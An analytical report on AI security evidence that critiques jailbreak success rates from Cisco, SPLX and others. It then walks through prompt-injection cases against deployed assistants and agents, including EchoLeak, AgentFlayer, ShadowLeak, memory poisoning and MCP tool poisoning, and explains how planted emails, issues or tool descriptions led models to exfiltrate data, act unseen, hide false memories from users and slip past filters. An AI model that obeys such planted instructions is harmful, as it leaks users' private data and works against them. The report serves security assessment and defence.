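Some answers to jailbreak prompts sound cooperative but contain nothing useful. StrongReject, a 2024 academic test that OpenAI later cited for GPT-5, gives these answers lower scores. Later researchers used the term "jailbreak tax" for the accuracy that a model's answers can lose under a jailbreak. A tester who checks only whether the model refused will miss both problems and overstate how much help an attacker would get.

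Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and each measures it accurately. Using the same judge for both is not enough. Their argument doesn't apply to a tester who only wants to show that an attack is possible, but it does apply when vendors use success rates to rank models, as they often do.

### Cisco's 100% for DeepSeek R1

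The best-known jailbreak success rate from a vendor is probably the 100% that Cisco reported for DeepSeek R1. This reasoning model had just become famous for matching American rivals at a much lower claimed cost. Researchers from Robust Intelligence, which Cisco had bought four months earlier, worked with academics at the University of Pennsylvania. They published their results on Friday 31 January 2025, and Fortune (2025) covered them that weekend.

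The researchers picked 50 HarmBench requests at random and ran an automatic jailbreaking program on each. Cisco said the program went beyond its earlier Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which one model writes many versions of an attack and another discards the least promising. A request counted as a success if the program found any jailbreak for it. Software checked whether R1 had refused, and people verified the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

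The program succeeded on all 50 requests. If its true success rate against R1 were 92.9%, a random sample of 50 would produce 50 successes about one time in 40, so 92.9% is the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval. This bound applies only to HarmBench requests attacked with this program and checked in this way, not to all harmful requests.

Cisco ran the same test on five American models, which ITPro listed as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Capacity reported that the program succeeded on 26% of requests for o1-preview and 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SecurityWeek reported that the highest rate after R1's was 96%, which TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* attributed to Llama.

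The test used 50 requests, so the 96% success rate against Llama means 48 successes, two fewer than against R1. That difference could easily be chance. Only 13 requests succeeded against o1-preview, which is good evidence that it resisted this program much better than R1 did. As several commenters on Cisco's post pointed out, the test is poor evidence that R1 was uniquely unsafe.

Cisco did not say how many versions of each request its program could try, which is a serious omission because a request counted as a success as soon as one version worked. Cisco said it set the temperature to 0, which it called "the most conservative setting". That setting makes a test easier to repeat, but the results on Llama 2 suggest that it doesn't make a model much more careful.

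Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The test can't establish this because it compared finished models from companies that differ in many ways. Llama 3.1 405B did almost as badly, although it is not a reasoning model. DeepSeek may just have put little work into safeguards.

The general finding has some independent support. NIST, a US government agency, says its Center for AI Standards and Innovation later evaluated three DeepSeek models, including R1, and also found security shortcomings.

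### SPLX's scores are not success rates

SPLX gave GPT-5 an overall score of 11 out of 100 with no system prompt, 57 with a basic one and 55 with SPLX's own. Journalists subtracted these scores from 100 and treated the results as failure rates. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) reported that the model "failed" 89%, 43% and 45% of the time. United Nations University repeated that it had failed 89% of "security tests".

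But the overall score combines security with three other categories: harmful content, trustworthiness (including made-up facts and spam) and "business alignment". SPLX gave GPT-5 just 2.26 for security without a system prompt, and subtracting that from 100 would give a failure rate of nearly 98%. The overall score mixes successful jailbreaks with very different failures, such as made-up facts, so subtracting it from 100 doesn't produce an attack success rate.

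The totals are also hard to reconcile with the category scores. GPT-5's four scores average 61 with the basic prompt and 69 with SPLX's prompt, but the published totals are lower and fall from 57 to 55. SPLX's prompt improved security by 12 points and business alignment by 24, left trustworthiness at 100, and reduced safety by about 6. The total could fall only if SPLX gave safety far more weight than the other categories or used a different kind of calculation.

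The business alignment score is especially hard to interpret. It measures whether a model refuses tasks outside its role and avoids promoting competitors. A model with no system prompt has no assigned role and no information about which business it serves, so it will almost inevitably score poorly. GPT-5 scored 1.74 and GPT-4o scored 0.

### Single messages and long conversations

In November 2025, Cisco published *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Cisco first sent each model 1,024 separate attack prompts from its private collection. It then used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, to hold conversations with the models and adapt its attacks to their replies. These conversations covered 96 harmful goals and used five strategies, such as starting with harmless questions and gradually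 asking for more.

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

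Chang and colleagues described the increase as twofold to tenfold, but their figures range from 1.7 to 8.5 times. The average rate rose about fivefold, from 13% to 64%. VentureBeat made the contrast look even bigger by reporting in a headline that models blocked 87% of single attacks but just 8% when attackers persisted. The 87% is the average for all eight models, while the 8% is close to the result for Mistral Large 2, the worst of them. On average, the models blocked about 36% of the persistent attacks.

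The increase may not show that conversation itself weakens a model's safeguards, because the two tests used different prompts and a conversation of five to ten turns gives an attacker several chances. If each turn were an independent attempt with a 13% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 50% of five-turn conversations and 75% of ten-turn ones. The reported average of 64% falls between these figures. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are much harder than others, but extra chances could explain a large part of the increase. Chang and colleagues could have tested this by also sending each single prompt five to ten times, and they proposed repeated prompts as future work.

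Chang and colleagues also didn't make clear what they counted to get the percentages. They wrote that they judged whether the attacker achieved its goal in each conversation, and that they held 499 conversations "across all models", or about 62 per model. But they reported a 55.52% success rate for role-play attacks on Phi-4, which would take at least 281 attempts to produce if it is a simple proportion. Even if they held 499 conversations with each model, only about 100 would have used role-play. They probably counted individual attacks within each conversation, as Cisco did in a later study, or averaged the results in a way they didn't describe.

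GPT-3.5 Turbo was both the attacker and the judge. Chang and colleagues said this dual role "ensured objective, automated assessment", but they reported no comparison with human judgments. They warned in a disclaimer that the results might include false positives and false negatives.

Chang and colleagues attributed Gemma's low jailbreak success rate in conversations to Google's emphasis on safety. Gemma was also by far the smallest model, with about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while Llama had 70 billion. A model that small may lose track of a long conversation or be unable to write a convincing harmful answer. Cisco could separate these explanations by testing larger versions of Gemma, and Chang and colleagues recommended comparing models of different sizes from the same family.

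### Cisco's 2026 tests of closed models

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, applied a similar method to 15 closed models, which developers offer only as a service. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and held 1,456 conversations in total. This time they made clear that they counted attacks. The conversations contained 6,986 attacks, or about 4.8 each.

| Model | Single prompts | Attacks in conversations |
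|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

The Grok results are the most useful to a buyer. The two rows describe the same model with one setting changed, so differences in company or training can't explain the gap. Turning reasoning on roughly halved the jailbreak success rate in conversations. A buyer couldn't have seen this in a report that gave only the name "Grok 4.1 Fast".

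Unlike most of the other models, Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks much better in conversations than against single prompts. An attacker in a conversation could always open with the best single prompt, so persistence can't have made the models safer. Cisco's single prompts must have included attacks that worked especially well on Nova and that the conversations didn't use. The difference between the two success rates partly reflects which prompts Cisco chose for each test, though Conley and Chang treat it as a warning sign and recommend a manual review when it exceeds 15 percentage points.

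The study is more open about its limits than Cisco's earlier ones. Conley and Chang explain that they deliberately included prompts with high success rates, so the figures do not estimate how often attacks succeed in the real world. They tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. They also reported margins of error, although these are probably too narrow. The margin for Claude Opus 4.5 in conversations is about 3 percentage points if every attack was independent. But attacks in the same conversation share a goal and tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the test would have only about 97 independent results, one per conversation, and the margin would be about 6 points. Eight of the 15 models had rates between 8% and 16%, so their order could easily change in another test.

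Conley and Chang did not recheck the judge's decisions. They wrote that the judge's reliability was "outside the scope" of their analysis and referred readers to Cisco's general method for labelling results. If the judge wrongly counted 5% of failed attacks as successes, those errors could account for nearly half of the 11.16% success rate reported for Claude Opus 4.5.

### More successful attacks but weaker defences

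Vendors use successful attacks to improve defences as well as to rank models. *PIPETTE*, an academic study of prompt injection, gives reason to doubt that a testing tool with a higher success rate is more useful for improving defences.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, ran two automatic attack tools on agents built from small language models. On the model Qwen3-4B, a tool called PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks, and one called RL-Hammer on 33.39%. The researchers trained separate copies of the model to resist the attacks that each tool had found. They then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks and recorded the highest success rate. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse:

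| Model and training method | After PISmith's attacks | After RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 25.0% |
| Llama 8B, imitation of correct behaviour | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct behaviour | 12.5% | 15.0% |

PISmith found more attacks on both models but produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. The gap is large only in the top row, at eight tasks out of 40. In the other rows it is one or two tasks. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, the researchers had also chosen 40 tasks on which simple attacks already worked against an unprotected model. The study therefore provides evidence that a higher success rate doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weaker evidence that it usually leads to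 a worse one.

He and his colleagues think both tools kept finding the same few tricks in different words, such as telling the agent that it had already finished the user's task. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick. The researchers built their own tool, PIPETTE, to reward attacks that use a new strategy, and at most 10% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against agents trained with it. They used a language model to judge which strategies were new and have not compared its judgments with those of humans, according to Help Net Security.

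The study also shows that a low attack success rate can be misleading if the agent completes few of its users' tasks. On Llama 8B, imitation training reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from about 40% to about 16%, even without an attack. In one test on Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard, a filter that discards suspicious content, stopped slightly more attacks than PIPETTE. But the agent it protected completed only 16% of users' tasks during the attack, compared with 58% for the agent trained with PIPETTE.

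### A checklist for vendor reports

A reader can judge a vendor's success rate much better if the report answers six questions:

- Did the vendor publish the harmful requests?
- Did it compare the judge's decisions with those of people and report the errors?
- Did it say how many tries each request received?
- Did it give the model version, temperature, system prompt and other settings?
- Did it measure how often the model or the defence refused harmless requests?
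- Did it test its own protective product on the same attacks?

| Report | Requests published | Judge validated | Tries stated | Settings stated | Harmless refusals measured | Product tested alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco on DeepSeek R1 | Public source, but no list of the 50 | People checked jailbreaks; no error rate | No | Temperature only | No | No |
| SPLX on GPT-5 | One example | No | Number of scenarios only | Types of system prompt only | No | Yes, its system prompt |
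| Chang and colleagues | No | No | Partly | Model names only | No | No |
| Conley and Chang | No | No | Partly | Partly; no temperature | No | No |

None of the four reports gives a judge's error rate or measures how often harmless requests are refused. Leaving out refusals is convenient for companies that sell filters, because a filter that blocks everything reduces the attack success rate to zero. Cisco recommended outside guardrails in both of its 2025 reports without showing how many of the successful attacks its own guardrails would have stopped. SPLX did test its own system prompt, and its mixed results for GPT-5 are more informative than a sales claim.

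Vendors can reply that full publication would help attackers. NeuralTrust wrote of its GPT-5 jailbreak that "we deliberately omit operational details", Security Boulevard reported. The concern is reasonable for working prompts and for the harmful parts of a model's answers. FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a published attack can remain useful for a long time. A private collection of prompts also makes a better test, because developers can't train their models to pass it.

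But this justifies leaving only one of the six questions partly unanswered. An attacker learns almost nothing from the number of tries, the temperature, the judge's error rate or the share of harmless requests that a filter blocked. Even the requests are often safe to publish, since HarmBench's are already public and the dangerous part is usually the jailbreak added to them. Cisco could have listed its 50 requests without revealing any working attacks. A vendor could give an independent laboratory private access to the prompts themselves and let it repeat a random sample of the tests.

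## Attacks demonstrated on deployed assistants and agents

Many assistants can read their user's email and open web addresses, so a stranger who never talks to the model may be able to make it act against the user. Jailbreak success rates don't measure this risk, because they describe what a model will write for the person typing to it. AI security vendors have demonstrated such attacks on products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Some of their findings are well confirmed, but others are supported only by the vendor's own account.

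### How useful features combine into a flaw

Suppose a small business connects an assistant to its mailbox to answer questions such as "When is the plumber coming?" The assistant searches the mailbox, reads the relevant messages and writes an answer, which may include a picture that the app downloads from the web. Every feature works as intended, but anyone can email the business, and the model may follow instructions in an email as if they came from the owner. If those instructions make it put a private detail into the address of a picture, the app will send that detail to whoever runs the website when it downloads the picture.

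Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. This is commercially awkward because customers want all three, and an email assistant that can't read messages from outsiders is not much use. Restricting what the assistant can send often reduces its usefulness the least, since few answers need a picture from an unknown website.

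The trifecta only explains theft. An assistant with permission to delete files could do serious damage without sending anything out.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, which Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, found in Microsoft 365 Copilot before Cato Networks bought Aim. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and their company's files. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study based on Aim's report.

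The attack starts with an email to an employee. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email lead the model to put sensitive information in a web address in its answer. The employee's app automatically requests that address, which sends the information to the attacker. Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click a link, though they do have to ask Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email.

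The attack got past three safeguards:

- A classifier checked incoming text for instructions aimed at the model. The attacker's email read like an ordinary request to a human.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise one way of writing them.
- A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites. One of the approved Microsoft services could pass a request on to any other site.

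The last two were ordinary software flaws that Microsoft could fix precisely. The first is much harder to fix because there are endless ways to word an instruction.

Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim published its findings on 11 June, about five months after its report rather than the usual 90 days. Microsoft confirmed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, thanked Aim and said that customers didn't need to do anything, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

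Nobody has identified a victim. Microsoft said attackers had not accessed users' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Outsiders can't check this because Microsoft holds the logs. A lack of customer complaints would be weak evidence by itself, since the attacker's email told Copilot not to mention the email, and a victim would have seen at most a broken image.

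Microsoft, a CNA, scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the NVD scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both assumed that an attacker could easily exploit the flaw over the network without an account or any action by the victim. Under CVSS version 3.1, such an attack scores 7.5 if it only exposes data within the flawed component, and can reach 9.3 only if the harm spreads beyond that component. Microsoft's assumption that the harm spreads seems reasonable for an assistant that searches a company's other systems, and Microsoft had an incentive to prefer the lower score.

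Aim described EchoLeak as the first zero-click AI vulnerability. Reddy and Gujral go further, calling it the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from a live AI product, although only researchers are known to have used it. Willison saw it as an extended version of attacks already found in a dozen products. One was Copilot itself, and *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an email attack on it that a researcher discovered in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack required the victim to click a link, so Aim's main advance was to remove the click.

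### AgentFlayer and Manus

Zenity presented a set of attacks called AgentFlayer at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. One was the poisoned-document attack on ChatGPT's connected services that Intel Capital described. Hackread's *AgentFlayer 0-click exploit abuses ChatGPT Connectors to Steal 3rd-party app data* called it "zero-click", although someone had to upload the document first.

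OpenAI confirmed that it had patched ChatGPT, and Salesforce said it had fixed the reported issue. Microsoft said the behaviour Zenity reported no longer worked. Google said it had deployed new "layered defenses", which leaves open whether the original attack would still succeed.

Zenity returned to Black Hat in August 2026 with attacks on five AI browsers, including Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. These browsers are especially exposed because they read web pages written by strangers while the user is logged in to other sites.

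In October 2026, Salt Labs, the research team of the security vendor Salt Security, described an attack on Manus, an AI agent that can connect to Gmail. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, Salt first sent an email with a hidden instruction, and Manus flagged it as malicious. The wording of the alert suggested that Manus had begun to follow the instruction before a safeguard stopped it. Salt then disguised code with an unusual encoding. Manus decoded it, ran it on a server, and only then warned the user.

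Salt's test, which ran a harmless statement, shows that a stranger's email could make Manus run code. But agents of this kind often run code in an isolated environment, and TechRadar's account doesn't show that the code could reach the victim's email or files. Salt reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty and said that it "has since been resolved". TechRadar quoted no statement from Meta. SC Media also covered the finding, but its only source was TechRadar, so its article isn't independent confirmation.

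### Four reports in July 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, wrote that four research teams had broken AI agents in four ways within about ten days. At least two of the teams were vendors, Manifold Security and PromptArmor. A third was a group of academics, and the fourth report came from the researcher Katie Paxton-Fear, whose employer ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) does not give. The four reports offer very different kinds of evidence:

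| Team | Vendor? | What the team did | Was it an attack on a product in public use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold Security | Yes | Made Claude for Chrome start tasks with a forged click | Yes |
| PromptArmor | Yes | Counted changes to services that connect to Claude and ChatGPT | No attack |
| Zhang and colleagues | No, academics | Planted false memories in agents by email | Real agent software, but in a test setting |
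| Paxton-Fear | Not stated | Trained a hidden fault into a downloadable model | No |

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model act on websites for the user. It offers nine preset tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or calendar. Manifold found that the extension didn't check whether a real person had clicked to start a task, so another extension with access to Claude's website could forge the click. By default, the user still has to approve the task before Claude reads anything. In "Act without asking" mode, the task runs immediately. Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode.

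The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the extension and confirmed that the check was missing. Its article explains how an attacker could start a task, but not how they would collect the results. Manifold classified the attack as indirect prompt injection, which is a poor fit because the attacker supplies no text. The cause is an ordinary coding error, and Manifold said one line of code would fix it.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and then closed it, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, an earlier flaw found by the security firm LayerX. On 7 July, eight releases later, Manifold found the relevant code unchanged. The Hacker News found no CVE, advisory or patch as of 14 July.

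PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors, which link an assistant to services such as Slack or Dropbox, for about six weeks. Nine minutes is the average time between changes across all of them. At that rate, an individual connector would change about once every 16 days, and 63% didn't change at all. More usefully, the report found that 21 connectors that could previously only read data gained the ability to create, edit or delete it. A company that approved one of them as read-only might not know that its assistant could now change data. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes.

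*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough experiment of the four. It tested agents that keep notes about their users between conversations. The attacker sends a single email, with no chance to adjust it. The attack counts as successful only if the agent saves a false memory, doesn't tell the user, and later acts on it. It succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases (87.5%) on OpenClaw, a personal agent, running GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 (71.4%) on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code tools. The researchers used a real mail server but invented the inboxes, and they assumed that users don't normally inspect an agent's memory.

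Paxton-Fear needed only ten malicious training examples and less than $100 to make a model produce dangerous code, according to ThreatCluster. HiddenLayer has demonstrated similar model backdoors, but Paxton-Fear added hers through training.

Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a digest from another vendor, made these mixed findings sound more dramatic. It said that four teams had produced "working exploits against production agents" and that the entry point was always content the agent read. Only Manifold's finding is clearly a working exploit against a production agent, and its entry point is code the attacker runs in another browser extension, not content the agent reads. Adversa's list of the four attacks counts Manifold's twice and leaves out Paxton-Fear's.

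### A finding that outsiders cannot check

Also in July 2026, Rein Security reported a chain of five weaknesses in the AI shopping assistant of a major retailer, which it did not name. Rein said it had found them on 12 March, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026).

There can be good reasons not to name the retailer, which may not have finished fixing the flaw or may have insisted on secrecy. But without a name, journalists can't ask the company whether the report is true, and its customers can't find out whether the flaw affected them. Rein also used the case to argue that LLM gateways, which inspect the text passing between an application and a model, don't provide enough protection. Readers can't judge that argument without knowing which gateway the retailer used or how it was set up.

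### Which findings are best verified

The table ranks five product findings from best to worst verified. It leaves out the other three July reports because none describes a specific flaw in a deployed product.

| Finding | Owner confirmed it | Fix shipped | CVE | Details published | Checked by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Aim) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No known repeat |
| Claude for Chrome (Manifold) | Partly: linked it to a known flaw | Not by 14 July 2026 | None by 14 July 2026 | Yes | The Hacker News inspected the code |
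| AgentFlayer on ChatGPT (Zenity) | Yes | Yes | None known | Yes | No known repeat |
| Manus (Salt) | Only by Salt's account | Yes, by Salt's account | None known | Yes | No known repeat |
| Shopping assistant (Rein) | No public confirmation | Not known | None known | Outline, without the target | Not possible |

EchoLeak comes first because Microsoft admitted a serious flaw in its own product. Its CVE is still less useful to outsiders than one for a program they can install, because GCVE's copy of the record has only a dash for the affected version and only Microsoft could run the old version again. Reddy and Gujral explained Aim's findings but did not reproduce them.

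Manifold's finding has no fix, but it ranks above AgentFlayer because anyone can download the extension and read its code. Someone who gives more weight to what the owner says could reasonably reverse the order. A missing CVE should count for little in either case, since companies often fix online services without requesting one.

Independent discovery would be stronger evidence than any of these checks, because rivals who find the same flaw separately are very unlikely to have invented it or misread a test. In a 2026 hacking contest described by Trend Micro, four teams attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and two of their entries used flaws that had already come up in the contest.

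### How often the conditions hold

In practice, a demonstrated attack succeeds only when several things happen together. Suppose an attacker emails 1,000 employees of a company. The message reaches 90% of inboxes, half of those recipients use the assistant that week, the assistant retrieves the message for a fifth of those users, and the model follows its instructions half the time. The attacker would get data from 45 employees, or 4.5%. Halving all four rates would reduce that to about three employees.

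Coverage of EchoLeak, AgentFlayer and Manus includes none of these rates. Even three victims may be a disaster for a company if one is the finance director, but a buyer deciding how much to spend on protection needs to know whether to expect closer to three or 45.

Some conditions are common. A 2026 survey by Menlo, quoted by TechRadar, found that 36% of consumers had given an AI agent access to their email. PromptArmor found that, by the end of June, 46% of ChatGPT's connectors and 55% of Claude's could change data, although a connector listed in a directory may not be widely used. Another Zenity demonstration, in which a link in an email made ChatGPT build an agent that took orders from the attacker, required narrower conditions. The Decoder reported that the victim had to be logged in, have access to a feature called Workspace Agents, and have connected at least one service such as Gmail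 or Slack. The victim also had to click the link.

Contests provide better estimates of how often models follow planted instructions. In a 2025 competition covering 22 models and 44 scenarios, indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%, according to The Decoder. But the contestants attacked simulated tasks, so these figures cover only the last step in the email example.

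### Fixes that close one path

In 2025, the security vendor Radware found an attack, ShadowLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature send data from a connected Gmail account to an outside website. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace of it on its own network. Radware reported the flaw in June and OpenAI fixed it in early August, but the attack later returned.

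OpenAI's fix stopped ChatGPT from adding information to a web address, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*. Radware then changed its method slightly and extracted data again. It named the new attacks ZombieAgent, and BeyondMachines said they could also make ChatGPT spy on connected accounts over the long term. The fix had blocked one way of putting data into a request, but ChatGPT could still read private email, take in text from strangers and contact outside websites.

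Microsoft seems to have responded to EchoLeak with both a narrow fix and a broader one. Reddy and Gujral say Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming messages, which closes the path that Aim used. They also say Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. These options should work however an attacker words the email, but Copilot then can't answer questions about the excluded messages. Microsoft leaves that choice to its customers, so whether the underlying weakness remains depends on how each company has set up Copilot.

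## Flaws in Model Context Protocol servers and agent tools

Many agents reach email, files and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic released it in November 2024 so that developers would not have to build a separate connection between every AI application and every service. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*.

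Vendors have found programming errors in the software around MCP, text that misleads the model, and a server that its author had altered to steal email. A software update can fix a programming error, but it helps much less against misleading text and doesn't help against a dishonest author.

### How a tool call works

The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the programming tool Cursor. A server is a small program that provides tools and can run on the user's computer or someone else's. The client is the part of the host that connects to a server, although vendors often call the whole application a client.

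Suppose Ana adds a weather server to Claude Desktop and asks whether she will need an umbrella in Lisbon:

| What happens | What Ana and the host take on trust |
|---|---|
| The host starts the server by running a command from its settings file | The command starts a weather server and does nothing else |
| The server sends a tool description, which explains that the tool gives the forecast for a city, and the host passes it to the model | The description contains no other instructions |
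| The model asks to use the tool with the word "Lisbon", and the host may ask Ana to approve | Ana can see everything the model is about to send |
| The server returns the tool result, "rain after 3 pm", and the host passes it to the model | The result contains only a forecast |

The model then tells Ana to take an umbrella. It reads a tool's description just as it reads her question, as aicentral's *The Model Context Problem* explains. It reads the tool's result the same way, so the description or the result can change what the model does next.

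### Programming errors in mcp-remote and MCP Inspector

When remote servers first appeared, many hosts could only use servers on the same computer. Developers connected these hosts to remote servers with a free program called mcp-remote. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) described a serious flaw in how the program handled logins. A remote server that requires a login gives mcp-remote the address of its login page, and mcp-remote opens that address in the user's browser. The program didn't check that the address was an ordinary web address, so a malicious server could send an address that made the user's computer run a command.

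On Windows, JFrog could run any command. On macOS and Linux, it could start programs but had less control over what they did. The attack worked against versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 when the victim connected to a malicious or hijacked server. An attacker on the same local network could also take over an unencrypted connection to a legitimate server.

Glen Maddern, the main maintainer, fixed the flaw in version 0.1.16. The CVE record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), links to the code change, so anyone can check both the error and the fix. The severity score had less outside scrutiny, since JFrog both issued the identifier, CVE-2025-6514, and scored the flaw 9.6, while the NVD's status for it is "Deferred", according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-6514*. The CVE record lists no exploitation, but that entry dates from the day JFrog published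 its findings, when attackers had had little time to use the flaw.

MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing servers during development, consists of a web page and a background program that starts servers on request. The background program accepted requests without a password. It was meant to be reachable only from the developer's own computer, but browsers let outside websites send it requests through a special network address. An attacker could therefore take control of a developer's computer if the developer visited a malicious page while running the Inspector.

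In June 2025, Lumelsky (2025) described this attack for Oligo in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*. Oligo had reported it to Anthropic on 18 April, and Anthropic replied that another researcher had already reported the flaw on 26 March. Tenable sent Anthropic its details on that date, according to its *Anthropic MCP Inspector Remote Code Execution*. The two companies thus seem to have found the same flaw separately, which is strong evidence that it was real.

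Tenable first asked Anthropic for a contact on 6 March and spent almost three weeks arguing about which disclosure rules would apply. Anthropic confirmed a fix on 13 June, 79 days after receiving the details. Version 0.14.1 requires a secret token for each session and rejects requests from websites that are not on an approved list. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw at 9.4 under CVSS version 4.0 in its record *CVE-2025-49596*. The flaw put people who build or test MCP servers at risk, not everyone who uses one. Lumelsky said Oligo had found copies of the Inspector exposed to the internet, but did not say how many.

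Neither attack has to fool a model. Like the commonest flaws in huntr's reports, these were familiar programming errors.

### Instructions hidden in tool descriptions

On 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs gave the name "tool poisoning" to an attack in which a malicious server hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. The model receives the full description, which users rarely see.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) reports two experiments with Cursor. In the first, the researchers made a tool that appeared to add two numbers. Its description contained instructions for the model to read private files, including the user's login keys, and send their contents along with the numbers. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window didn't show the stolen text.

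In the second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious one. Cursor read in the malicious server's description that all email had to go to a particular address, and it then sent the user's messages there even when the user named a different recipient. Reading the malicious tool's description, without using the tool, was enough to change how Cursor used the trusted one, an effect the researchers called "shadowing".

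Invariant Labs also warned of "rug pulls", in which a server changes its description after the user has approved it. The company recommended that hosts show users the full description, reject any description that has changed since approval, and keep servers from influencing one another, for which it suggested its own security product.

The two experiments show that the attack was possible on Cursor in early 2025. The post also named Anthropic, OpenAI and Zapier as susceptible, but included no tests of their products and no count of failed attempts. Better evidence came that August from MCPTox, an academic benchmark. MCPTox tested 20 agents with 1,312 malicious test cases for 45 real MCP servers. The attack succeeded 72.8% of the time on the most vulnerable model, OpenAI's o1-mini, and over 60% on several others, according to aicentral. More capable models tended to do worse because they followed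 instructions more reliably. The models aicentral names are all old now, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

Tool poisoning adds little to an attack when the user installs the malicious server on their own computer, because the attacker's program is then already running there and could read the files directly. It matters more for remote servers, whose code runs elsewhere and can reach the user's files only by getting the model to fetch them.

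No single update can remove the problem, because the model needs descriptions to use tools. Willison treated tool poisoning as a new form of prompt injection.

### The GitHub demonstration

Even a server that isn't malicious can deliver an attacker's text to an agent. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read and change a user's code repositories. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. For *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Invariant Labs posted an issue containing instructions to the model, then asked Claude Desktop to look through the repository's open issues.

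The agent read the planted issue, collected information from the same user's private repositories, and published it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The researchers had set up the repositories for the demonstration, so the attack exposed no real user's data.

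The attack needed an agent with access to public and private repositories, and a user who asked about the issues. Claude Desktop normally asks the user to approve each action. Invariant Labs argued that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop checking, but gave no figures. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* noted that careful checking would prevent the theft.

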